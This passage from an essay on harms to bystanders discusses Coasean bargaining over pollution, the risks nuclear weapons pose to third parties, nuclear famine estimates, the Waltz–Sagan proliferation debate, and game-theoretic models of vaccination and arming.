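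Coase also argued that if bargaining costs nothing, the two sides will reach the efficient result whoever has the legal right. Suppose all the harm from the plant in the table falls on one laundry, because soot dirties its clean sheets. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the plant will eliminate three tons and buy permission to emit the other two, because emitting each of those is worth more to the plant than the $300 it costs the laundry. If instead the plant has a right to pollute, the laundry will pay it to eliminate the first three tons, but won't offer enough for the fourth. The legal right determines who pays whom, but either way the plant emits two tons, just as it would under Pigou's tax.

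That difference is large for the people who pay. A poor family might be unable to pay the plant to stop the smoke, however much it wanted to, and the bargain would then reflect how much money the family had. Reciprocity is also a weaker point in ethics than in economics. A baby's parents and the plant's owner don't necessarily have equal claims just because the harm requires both the smoke and a baby to breathe it. Coase's point is most persuasive in cases like the doctor's, where the person harmed arrived second and could have built somewhere else.

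A plant and a laundry could plausibly bargain over pollution, but bargaining is much harder in a city with 1,000 sources of pollution and a million residents, which has a billion pairs of polluter and victim. If the plant in the table spread its harm evenly over those residents, each would lose about 55 cents a year, less than the cost of writing to complain. If the residents had a legal right to clean air, the plant would need a million signatures, and the last person to sign could hold out for an enormous payment. If the plant had a legal right to pollute, each resident could leave it to others to pay for cleaner air and still breathe it. Residents also wouldn't know what to ask for, because the few who will die from the smoke can't tell who they are. With carbon dioxide, many of the people who should take part in the bargaining have not been born.

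Coase wrote that government regulation was particularly likely to improve matters where many people were involved, as is normally the case with smoke. He also warned that regulation has its own costs, which can exceed the harm it prevents. A government has to estimate both to find out whether they do.

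## How the spread of nuclear weapons endangers bystanders

Unlike a coal plant, a nuclear arsenal can sit idle for decades without hurting anyone. The states that own one usually hope never to fire it. They want it for deterrence, preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. People in other countries are in danger if deterrence fails, if a weapon goes missing, or if one explodes without a decision to go to war. Making and testing the weapons also endangers these people by releasing radioactive material.

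### How one state's weapons reach other people

Deliberate use is the most obvious way nuclear weapons could harm bystanders. *The new nuclear terror* (Stallard, 2026) reports that in autumn 2022, as Ukrainian troops drove back the Russian army, the CIA estimated a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order a tactical nuclear strike if the rout continued. American officials warned Moscow of "catastrophic consequences". Russia gave up the city of Kherson that November and used no nuclear weapon. The warnings may have worked, the estimate may have been too high, or the world may have been lucky.

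A nuclear war could also start by mistake. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. The system's satellite had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Petrov had several minutes to think. An officer in India or Pakistan might have less time, because a missile can fly between the two countries in about ten minutes or less.

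Accidents with nuclear weapons can do damage even in peacetime. In January 1966 an American bomber collided with its refueling plane over Spain, which had no nuclear weapons, and four hydrogen bombs fell near the village of Palomares. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over the fields.

Thieves can take a weapon, the material for one or the knowledge to make one. In 2007 armed men broke into Pelindaba, a South African site that stored weapons-grade uranium. They shot an employee but left without the uranium. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Deterrence is little help against a terrorist group that steals a bomb, because the group may have no territory to threaten.

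One state's weapons can also lead its rivals to want their own. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, ten years after China's first test, and Pakistan began its weapons program partly because of India's. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would follow if Iran built a bomb. But rivals often don't build weapons in response. South Korea and Japan, which rely on American protection, did not do so after North Korea's first test in 2006. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s. Most governments instead signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nine states have nuclear weapons today.

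### Harm from tests and production

Of the ways nuclear weapons endanger bystanders, only radioactive fallout has already harmed large numbers of them. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15 because a form of lithium they had assumed was inert added to the explosion. Fallout fell on the people of Rongelap, about 100 miles away, and on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese tuna boat outside the zone the United States had told ships to avoid. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The United States paid Japan $2 million the next year without accepting legal liability.

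That explosion was one of 67 American tests in the islands between 1946 and 1958. Their combined power was more than 7,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026). The United States governed the islands at the time as a United Nations trustee. When islanders petitioned the UN to stop the tests, its Trusteeship Council passed resolutions that let them continue. Awa Dabo, the UN's deputy human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council in October 2026 that the tests' health effects, including higher rates of cancer, had touched "virtually every Marshallese family", according to UN News' *World News in Brief* (2026). The people of Bikini and Rongelap still cannot live on their home atolls.

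A tribunal in the islands assessed personal injury and property claims at more than $2.3 billion. The United States had provided a fund of only $150 million under a settlement it regards as final. No claimant has received full payment. The settlement did not cover environmental damage or harm to future generations.

Americans who lived near test sites have done better, although many waited a long time. The government pays people who developed certain cancers after living downwind of tests inside the United States, under the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990. People downwind of the first test, in New Mexico in 1945, qualified only when Congress revived and widened the law in 2025 (Axios, *Trinity Test-area residents to finally get reparations 80 years later*, 2025). The Justice Department (2026) announced on 17 November that it had approved more than 14,000 of over 67,000 claims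 under the revived law and awarded more than $1 billion. Claims must arrive by the end of 2027, but leaders of the Navajo Nation, where many families worked in uranium mines, want a longer extension, according to Native News Online.

The law does not require claimants to prove what caused their illness, the problem that defeats most lawsuits over smoke. No doctor can tell whether fallout caused a particular cancer, so the government presumes that it did if the claimant lived in a listed area at the right time and has a listed disease. Some of the money must therefore go to people who would have fallen ill anyway, which seems reasonable if it ensures that those who would not have are paid. The Justice Department's *AWARDS TO DATE AS OF 07/27/2026* (2026) shows that by July 2026 the department had approved 3,170 downwind claims under the revived law, at $100,000 each, and denied three. Nearly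 19,000 were still pending, so the share of denials may rise.

The law also covers uranium workers and people who lived near waste from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The workers chose their jobs, but neither the government nor their employers warned many of the miners that the work could cause lung cancer. Those miners' consent does not meet Mill's condition that consent be "undeceived".

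A state that built nuclear weapons today would probably do less damage to bystanders through testing than the first five nuclear powers did. Those five all tested in the atmosphere, and Yami Lester, who lost his sight in South Australia, was living near Britain's tests there. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested only underground.

### Famine in countries outside the war

The famine estimates by Xia and colleagues depend on several steps. Burning cities send up soot, which sunlight heats and lifts above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot then blocks sunlight and cools the earth for about a decade. Xia's team calculated how much food each country would lose, and then how many people each could still feed.

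| War | Weapons on cities | Soot (million metric tons) | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
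| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| US and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In every scenario, famine threatens at least nine times as many people as the explosions kill. Many of the people threatened by famine live far from the fighting. In the third scenario, the calories that China, Russia, the United States, France, North Korea and Britain produce from crops and fishing fall by 30% to 86%. In India and Pakistan, they fall by less than 10%, not counting the destruction from the war, because the climate is warmer and crops there can tolerate more cooling.

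The number of deaths also depends on what other governments do. The table's figures are for a world in which countries stop trading food and people eat half of the grain that would have fed livestock. After the smallest war, the world's major crops would yield 7% fewer calories, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. Everyone could still eat enough if countries shared the food evenly. A family in a food-importing country would go hungry in that scenario partly because its suppliers had banned exports. After the largest war, crop calories would fall by about 90%, and sharing could not prevent mass starvation.

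The estimate of more than 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan is based on bombs of 100 kilotons, but the largest yield that either country has claimed for a test is about 45 kilotons. With 250 bombs the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima, the estimate is 926 million deaths.

Scientists disagree more about the soot. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires from a war with 100 small bombs and concluded that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. University scientists replied that the simulated district, a suburb of Atlanta, had much less to burn than a crowded South Asian city. Smoke from wildfires in Canada and Australia has risen into the stratosphere the way the famine models predict, but the largest of those fires sent up perhaps 20,000 metric tons of soot, 1/250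 of the amount in the smallest war in the table.

A US National Academies committee reviewed the dispute in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) without taking a side. It identified major uncertainties at every step from the explosions to the harvest, and did not cover radioactive fallout. According to Ross (2025) in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, existing studies largely agree that a great deal of soot at high altitude would cool the whole planet, but disagree about how much would get there. Ross also observes that university scientists mostly predict severe cooling while weapons laboratory scientists mostly doubt it, and suspects that the laboratories' interest in a strong nuclear force has influenced their judgment. That is a reason to check their work closely, but it does not settle how high the soot would rise. For now, the famine figures show what could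 plausibly happen if the soot did rise, but nobody can say with confidence how likely that is.

### How small yearly risks add up

If the chance of nuclear war in any year is p, the chance of getting through that year without one is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one war in n years is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance each year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
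|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 0.25% | 2.5% | 12% | 22% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |

Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* compares the risk from nuclear weapons to a frequent flyer's risk of a long delay. If the chance of a long delay is 1 in 100 on each flight, the traveler will probably have had at least one after 100 flights.

The formula assumes that p is known and constant, but it is neither. Risk is concentrated in crises such as the one in autumn 2022, and uncertainty about p changes the long-term risk. Suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be 2% or practically zero. The average is 1%, but the risk over 50 years is 32%, rather than the 39% that a known yearly chance of 1% would give, because in half the possible cases almost no risk builds up.

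Eighty years without a nuclear war cannot establish how high the yearly risk is. A risk of 2% a year looks doubtful, because the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would be only about 20%. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance would be about 45%.

The probability of a nuclear catastrophe can't be calculated from history, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Respondents estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, or roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year. A sample of the American public answered 10%.

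Earlier surveys gave very different results. In 2005, 79 security specialists put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%, or 2.2% a year. In 2022, a group of superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.5%, or less than 0.06% a year. The 2005 estimate is about 40 times the 2022 one, partly because an attack with one bomb is much more likely than a war that kills a tenth of humanity.

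No one can yet check whether superforecasters or nuclear experts are better at judging this danger. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were answered within a few years, and they may be worse at judging events that have never happened. The experts have studied nuclear weapons for longer, but people who think the danger is serious may be more likely to enter the field. Most of the people Williams and colleagues surveyed lived in the United States, Western Europe or South Asia. Very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the most likely wars would begin.

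Even with an agreed probability, the comparison with pollution would depend on how many people a nuclear catastrophe killed. A 5% chance of 10 million deaths over 20 years averages 25,000 deaths a year, far fewer than the 4.9 million a year from outdoor fine particles. But 10 million is the minimum death toll for such a catastrophe. If one in ten such catastrophes killed 5 billion people, the average would be more than 1 million deaths a year. Nearly all of those deaths would come from the largest wars, for which the evidence is weakest.

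### More nuclear states, more pairs of rivals

Among n nuclear-armed states there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so nine states make 36 pairs, ten make 45 and twelve make 66. If every pair were equally dangerous, an increase from nine nuclear states to twelve would raise the risk of war by 83%.

Most pairs of nuclear-armed states are not dangerous. Britain and France are allies, and Israel and North Korea have no dispute worth a war. Williams and colleagues asked experts about five confrontations: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. The experts thought the risk was spread fairly evenly among them. These confrontations involve only six of the 36 pairs, three of which are Russia with the United States, Britain and France. Israel and Iran are not a nuclear pair, since Iran has no nuclear weapons.

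The added risk depends heavily on which state acquires nuclear weapons next. Any tenth nuclear state would add nine pairs of nuclear states, 25% more than now. The median expert thought that if Iran acquired nuclear weapons, the risk of catastrophe would rise by 50%. Switzerland would add the same number of pairs but probably almost no risk, unless someone stole its weapons or another state used them as an excuse to build its own.

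Counting pairs of countries also leaves out how one rivalry can affect another. India builds weapons with China in mind, and Pakistan responds to India, so a decision by China can raise the danger between India and Pakistan.

### Would more nuclear states make war rarer?

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that the spread of nuclear weapons might make war less likely. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that governments start wars when they expect to win with bearable losses, and that they often misjudge this, as Europe's leaders did in 1914. He thought nuclear weapons made such a mistake unlikely, because any leader can see that even a few bombs could destroy the country's main cities. A small arsenal would be enough to deter an attack, provided that some of it would survive a first strike. Waltz wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly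 so that rivals would have time to adjust to each other's arsenals.

His evidence was mainly the record of nuclear rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for more than forty years and never fought each other directly on a large scale. Soviet and Chinese troops killed one another on their border in 1969, and both governments then drew back. India and Pakistan fought major wars in 1965 and 1971, but have fought only limited ones since their 1998 nuclear tests.

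Scott Sagan, another American political scientist, replied that governments do not control their weapons as tightly as this argument assumes. In *The Perils of Proliferation* (1994) and in a book he wrote with Waltz, he argued that military organizations follow their own routines and interests, which can make deterrence fail even when no leader wants war. In the early 1950s, senior American officers urged an attack on the Soviet Union before its arsenal grew, and civilian leaders refused. Sagan worried that new nuclear states with weak civilian control would lack that restraint. Routines can also make weapons easier to find and destroy. Soviet crews in Cuba in 1962 laid out their missile sites in the pattern they used at home, which American analysts recognized in aerial photographs.

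Sagan found some of his best evidence in the US arsenal, which looked the safest. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. The report was false, and came about because someone had been running a training tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. Sagan saw little reason to expect a poor country in its first years with the bomb to do better than a rich one with years of experience.

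Waltz answered that none of these failures had led to a nuclear explosion, and that a small arsenal is easier to guard than a large one. The absence of a disaster is evidence for his view, but like the eighty years of peace, and for the same reason, it is weaker evidence than it seems. Several of the incidents ended well because one person guessed correctly.

Waltz and Sagan both claimed support from the 1999 war in the Kargil district of Kashmir, which began after Pakistani soldiers crossed into territory that India controlled. Waltz emphasized that the fighting stayed small. Sagan noted that the Pakistani planners seem to have believed their new nuclear weapons would protect them from a full Indian response. The two readings are compatible, because nuclear weapons may make small wars more tempting and large ones less likely. In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles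 and drones for four days and then stopped, which also fits both readings.

Statistical studies have not resolved the disagreement. Robert Rauchhaus's *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009) found that war was far less likely between two nuclear-armed states than between other pairs. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller's *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) used methods they considered better suited to rare events and found no significant difference. There are so few nuclear pairs and so few wars that one or two cases can change the result.

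Waltz and Sagan mostly argued about how often wars would happen, but the danger to bystanders also depends on how far the harm would travel. Conventional wars can kill people far from the front too. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed about 3 million people, after Japan's conquest of Burma cut off rice imports and British wartime policies made the shortage worse. If nuclear weapons have prevented another world war, people in many non-nuclear countries have benefited. A conventional war between India and Pakistan, though, would do little harm to a family in Canada. If nuclear weapons made a major war between those two countries ten times rarer, Indians and Pakistanis might well be safer, but the Canadian family would be in more danger, because a war could now turn nuclear and ruin Canada's harvests.

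## Why reasonable individual choices produce collective harm

A government that builds nuclear weapons because its rival has them may well make its own people safer, but it doesn't consider what a nuclear war could do to a Canadian family's harvest. A parent who declines a vaccine or a firm that burns coal can have reasons that seem just as sensible. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how such decisions can produce an outcome nearly everyone wanted to avoid. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it, and its definition leaves out the effects on bystanders.

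### The vaccination game

Suppose that parents care only about their own child and that a vaccine always works. If nobody else vaccinates, an unvaccinated child will almost certainly catch measles, so vaccination is the safer choice. If nearly everyone else vaccinates, the child will probably never be exposed to the virus, so even a very small risk from the vaccine can outweigh the risk of measles. At some vaccination rate in between, the two choices look equally risky. Bauch and Earn (2004) calculated that rate in *Vaccination and the theory of games*.

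Their model uses r for the risk parents see in the vaccine, divided by the risk they see in catching measles. An r of 0.5 means that they think the vaccine is half as dangerous as the disease. R0 is again the basic reproduction number, and p is the share of children who get the vaccine. When measles circulates steadily, each case leads to one more, which happens when a share 1/R0 of the population can still catch it. All those people belong to the unvaccinated share, 1 − p, so an unvaccinated child's chance of escaping measles for life is 1/(R0(1 − p)). Parents are indifferent when the chance of catching measles equals r:

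1 − 1/(R0(1 − p)) = r

p = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − r)).

The herd immunity threshold for a perfect vaccine is 1 − 1/R0. If parents decide out of self-interest and see any risk in the vaccine, coverage falls short of that threshold. For example, if R0 is 15 and parents think the vaccine is half as risky as infection (r = 0.5), coverage settles at 1 − 1/7.5, or about 87%, while the threshold is about 93%.

At 87% coverage, about 133,000 of every million children are unvaccinated, and half of them, about 67,000, catch measles. Vaccinating another 67,000 would end the spread, so in the long run each extra vaccination prevents one infection. Half of that benefit goes to the vaccinated child, who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of catching measles, and half goes to other people. Parents who count only the benefit to their own child see it as equal to the harm, although by their own estimate of the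 risks the vaccination does twice as much good as harm overall.

The size of the shortfall depends heavily on r. With R0 at 15, the formula gives these results:

| Vaccine's perceived risk relative to measles (r) | Self-interested coverage | Infections per million births |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 93.3% | 67 |
| 0.1 | 92.6% | 7,400 |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 67,000 |
| 0.8 | 66.7% | 267,000 |
| 0.9 | 33.3% | 600,000 |
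| 1 or more | 0% | 933,000 |

The measles vaccine is far safer than measles, so parents with an accurate view of both would be near the top of the table, where free riding makes almost no difference. In the model, coverage falls well below the threshold only if parents greatly overestimate the vaccine's danger. This suggests that fear is the larger problem, although free riding keeps coverage just short of the threshold even when fear is slight.

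If a scare convinces parents that a vaccine is more dangerous than the disease, coverage in Bauch and Earn's model drops to zero. The drop is larger for very contagious diseases because their coverage was higher to begin with. Coverage in the model is also hard to restore, even if most of the fear goes away. In England and Wales, coverage fell in the 1970s after a scare over the whooping cough vaccine and again after one over the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold*, fitted data on such scares better by assuming that parents also learn from one another. For whooping cough, their model could in some circumstances predict coverage and cases up to ten years ahead.

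### A valley full of wood stoves

In a hypothetical valley, 1,000 households heat with wood. Switching to a clean heater would cost a household $500 a year. The smoke from each stove does $2,000 of harm a year, spread evenly over the valley, so every household, including the stove's owner, bears $2 of it.

| Other households burning wood | Yearly cost to a household that burns wood | Yearly cost to a household that switches |
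|---|---|---|
| None | $2 | $500 |
| 499 | $1,000 | $1,498 |
| 999 | $2,000 | $2,498 |

Burning wood is $498 cheaper in every row, so a self-interested household keeps its stove. When all 1,000 households do this, each loses $2,000 a year, four times what it would pay if everyone switched. This is a many-person prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects each get a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do.

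If more than 250 households switched together, they would come out ahead even if the rest kept burning wood. With 251 fewer stoves, each household that switched would avoid $502 in harm at a cost of $500. But any one of them could then come out another $498 ahead by going back to wood. Two neighbors might prevent this by each agreeing to switch only as long as the other did. Among 1,000 households, however, one more stove is hard to notice, and nobody would resume burning wood to punish a single cheat. A tax of the kind Pigou proposed would solve the problem by making each stove cost its owner about $2,000 more.

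A stove owner's best choice is the same whatever the neighbors do, whereas a parent's depends on how many other parents vaccinate. Parents are more like two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift, each of whom hopes the other will dig but would rather dig than stay there all night. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, a 2026 review, concludes that no single game fits all vaccination decisions. If a vaccine works only partly, for example, a vaccinated child may still catch measles in a town full of it, and vaccination becomes more worthwhile as more families do it. Coverage can then tip from low to high, as *The Vaccination Game* (2005) shows, so if enough families start vaccinating, the rest may follow.

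The households in the valley breathe their own smoke, so they have a reason to agree on a rule. If the wind carried all the smoke into the next valley, they would face no dilemma. Burning wood would be best for each household and for their valley as a whole, while the people in the next valley would suffer all the harm. The Portland plant, whose smoke blew into New Jersey, was largely a problem of this second kind.

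### Arming out of fear

A state that builds weapons only to defend itself can still frighten its neighbors, who cannot be sure of its intentions and may arm in turn. Each state then has more weapons but may be less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) traces this dilemma to the lack of a world authority that could enforce promises. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but the navy Britain needed before the First World War to keep its shipping lanes open could also seize Germany's colonies and trade, whatever Britain intended.

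Jervis compares two games that might describe such rivals. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side would choose to abstain if it were sure the other would. The second name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if every man stays at his post, while any of them can leave to catch a rabbit alone. The two games differ only in which outcome a state likes best:

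| Outcome for a state | Rank in a prisoner's dilemma | Rank in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It arms and its rival does not | 1st | 2nd |
| Neither arms | 2nd | 1st |
| Both arm | 3rd | 3rd |
| Its rival arms and it does not | 4th | 4th |

In an assurance game, two states that both prefer a world without nuclear weapons can still end up with them, because each may arm if it doubts that the other will abstain. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 10, arming alone at 8, mutual arming at 4 and being the only one unarmed at 0. If q is the chance that its rival will abstain, abstaining is worth 10q on average and arming is worth 4 + 4q, so the state should abstain only if q is above two thirds. If being the only one unarmed would mean conquest, valued at −20, q would have to be above 92%.

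Jervis considers this fear of being exploited the strongest cause of the security dilemma, and anything that makes a betrayal survivable weakens that fear. American protection probably weakens it for Japan and South Korea. Jervis explains the American debate over the hydrogen bomb in a similar way. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic.

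Proliferation looks most like an assurance game when neighbors fear each other's weapons more than they want their own. Argentina and Brazil both had secret nuclear programs, gave them up and in 1991 agreed to inspect each other's facilities. Saudi Arabia has said it would build a bomb if Iran did, which also fits this game if the statement was sincere. A government that wants to be the only nuclear power in its region, perhaps to coerce its neighbors, is in a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections can solve an assurance game by showing each side that the other is keeping its word, but in a prisoner's dilemma they help only if someone will punish cheating.

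Officials may not notice that mutual restraint is possible. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compares what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did and if both did, and recommends building. It never mentions the possibility that neither would build.

The 1983 article *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually poor models of relations between states. One reason to agree is that states rarely have to choose only once, at the same moment and without knowing what the others are doing. A nuclear program takes years and is hard to hide completely, so a worried neighbor can often wait and watch. Scott Sagan has argued that prestige and domestic politics matter as well as security, and a state that wants a bomb for prestige may build one even if no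 neighbor threatens it.

Two nuclear rivals can solve their own problem and still leave others in danger, like households whose smoke blows into the next valley. If Waltz is right that nuclear weapons keep the peace between rivals, the two face no dilemma, and only bystanders have a reason to object.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Smoke from the stoves adds up, and economists had usually assumed that contributions to a public good do too. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. When each landowner on an island builds a stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods, so everyone's protection depends on the weakest effort. When several batteries fire at a missile heading for a city, a single hit saves the city, so its protection depends only on the best effort.

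Hirshleifer argued that people shirk less when the weakest effort decides the outcome. A landowner who skimps on a flood wall floods along with everyone else, however high the neighbors build theirs. Shirking is worst when only the best effort counts, because one person's success makes everyone else's work unnecessary. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these predictions in experiments where players moved in turn, and the results strongly supported them. The paper also observes that people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts.

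The harm from carbon dioxide depends almost entirely on the total amount emitted, while the harm from fine particles also depends on where each source is. Because no single polluter can spoil the air for everyone or clean it alone, the dilemma over smoke is hard to resolve.

Within a town where everyone mixes, vaccinations also add up, although each one matters more as coverage nears the herd immunity threshold. Across a country, the places with the lowest coverage matter more, because well-vaccinated schools cannot make up for one with low coverage. Eradicating a disease worldwide is the extreme case, because a virus that survives in just one place still threatens all the others.

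Nuclear weapons combine the two patterns. Each dangerous rivalry adds to the chance of war, so this part of the risk is a sum. But any one nuclear state can start a war, and thieves need only one badly guarded store of uranium. Hirshleifer's reason for optimism is weaker here because it works best when the weakest contributor wants the same protection as everyone else and can afford its share. A poor state may lack the money for good guards, and a state that wants a bomb does not see its own restraint as a benefit.

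Some of the remedies depend on the best effort by any one party, though none of the three harms does. Once one laboratory has invented a vaccine, every country can use it, so each government is tempted to let another pay for the research.

### How people actually behave

The simplest version of the vaccination game does not explain how smallpox disappeared by 1980 when vaccination was voluntary in many places. *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* (Perisic and Bauch, 2009) offers an explanation based on self-interest. In its simulation, 5,000 people compared the vaccine's risk each day with the risk of catching a disease from sick contacts. The disease killed 30% of patients. When people had about ten contacts each, one sick contact gave a person a 2% daily chance of infection, and so a 0.6% chance of a fatal infection. This exceeded the vaccine's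 perceived 0.1% risk of death, so people around each patient chose vaccination and the outbreak stopped. With 100 contacts and the same overall danger, each sick contact would pose a 0.2% risk of infection and a 0.06% risk of death. That is lower than the vaccine's perceived risk, so people would wait too long. Smallpox resembles the first case because it spreads mostly through close contact. Measles can reach many more people, so Bauch and Earn's more pessimistic model suits it better.

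Self-interest is a weaker explanation for how parents responded to an Israeli vaccination campaign in 2013. Most children had already had the injected polio vaccine, but after health officials found poliovirus in sewage, the government asked parents to add the oral vaccine. The oral vaccine does more to stop spread but gave these children no further protection against paralysis. Within weeks, 79% of them had received it. *Prosocial polio vaccination in Israel* (Wells, Huppert and colleagues, 2020) found that a model with some concern for others was 17 times more likely to produce that coverage than a purely selfish one.

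But many of the parents had misunderstood the campaign. In a survey, only 55% knew that its purpose was to protect other people, and about 79% gave self-interest as their main reason for vaccinating. Arab parents were less likely than secular Jewish parents to understand the purpose (about a quarter did, compared with two thirds), but their reported coverage was higher (88%, compared with 64%). The outbreak was centered in Arab communities, which may also explain part of the difference in coverage. Wells and colleagues estimated that 38% of the population was willing to act for others, and calculated that explaining the campaign better could have reduced coverage, because parents who cared only about their own child would have learned that they had nothing to gain.

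In *Nash versus Kant*, De Donder, Llavador and colleagues (2024) surveyed adults in six countries to compare two models of how parents decide about measles vaccination. A Nash parent takes other people's choices as given, while a Kantian parent asks whether she would be happy if everyone changed their behavior in the same way. The Kantian model fit the data better in all six countries.

Pure self-interest can explain little of the paper's American data. An unvaccinated child had about a 0.045% chance of catching measles by age five, and the median respondent thought that 0.3% of cases ended in death or severe disability. Together these give a risk of such harm of between one and two in a million. A selfish parent who knew the chance of infection and thought the vaccine was any more dangerous than that would refuse it, yet 83% of the parents had vaccinated. Some may have been following a doctor's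 advice or a school's rules, and few would have known how rare measles was. Both models also assume that parents get a small satisfaction from doing what doctors and neighbors expect, so the evidence for Kantian reasoning is weaker than the evidence against pure self-interest.

When De Donder and colleagues asked Americans to imagine that herd immunity already had a disease under control, 68% said this would encourage them to vaccinate their own child, and only 6% said it would discourage them. Free riders would give the opposite answer. But people may not act as they say they would in a hypothetical situation, and high coverage may simply persuade parents that a vaccine is safe. Some people do free ride. Among Americans who had refused vaccination or would refuse it, 31% said a very important reason was that a child would be safe without it if coverage was already high, while 56% said fear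 of severe side effects was very important.

Concern for others may raise vaccination coverage, but not enough. De Donder and colleagues describe an earlier study of flu vaccination, which estimated that people gave other people's risk about a quarter of the weight they gave their own. Its model predicted coverage of 27% if everyone were selfish, 34% with the estimated level of concern and 46% if people gave others' risk the same weight as their own.

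How people decide whether to vaccinate also affects which remedy works better. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016) reviews simulations in which a government spends a fixed budget on either free vaccine for some people or a discount for everyone. Free vaccine works better if people copy successful neighbors, because those who receive it set an example. The discount works better if people calculate their own risk, because giving some people free vaccine makes the rest feel safer, and they refuse to pay full price.

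There is less evidence on polluters and governments. The Portland plant stopped burning coal only after a federal order, which both the prisoner's dilemma and the simpler case of smoke blowing next door would predict. A firm with competitors and shareholders is probably less able to be generous than a parent is. Far fewer states have built nuclear weapons than Kennedy forecast, which shows that fear does not always lead states to arm. But there are too few cases to establish which game their leaders thought they were playing.

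### The three cases compared

These games explain why people create a risk, but whether others may stop them also depends on what stopping them involves. Compulsory vaccination is the only one of the three restrictions that acts on a person's body, and the only one that nobody can reverse, because a vaccine cannot be removed once a child has had it. A closed power plant can reopen, and a state that has given up nuclear weapons can try to rebuild them, as South Africa could after dismantling its six bombs.

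| | Refusing a vaccine | Pollution | Nuclear proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of choosers | Millions of families | Thousands of large plants, and billions of people who drive or heat a home | Nine nuclear-armed states and the few others that might join them |
| How contributions combine | A sum with a threshold within a community; weakest effort for eradication | A sum, weighted by location for fine particles | Weakest effort for theft; a sum of risks across rivalries |
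| Reversibility | Parents can vaccinate later, but cannot undo an infection's lasting harm | Fine particles leave the air within weeks; much carbon dioxide stays for more than a century | States can dismantle weapons but not forget how to build them; a war's damage would be permanent for its victims |
| Bystander's ability to escape | An early dose from six months; before that, isolation | Moving away from smoke, at a high cost; almost none from climate change | Almost none |
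| What a restriction limits | Control over one's own or one's child's body | Use of property | National sovereignty |

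## Whether one small contribution wrongs anyone

In the hypothetical valley heated by wood stoves, each stove costs every household $2 a year, and its owner might reasonably ask whether so small a cost wrongs anyone. A parent whose refusal hardly changes a school's vaccination rate, or a driver whose exhaust has no measurable effect on the climate, could ask the same question. Yet the stoves together cost every household far more than clean heaters would. If no owner does anything wrong, the people who breathe the smoke seem to have no complaint against anyone.

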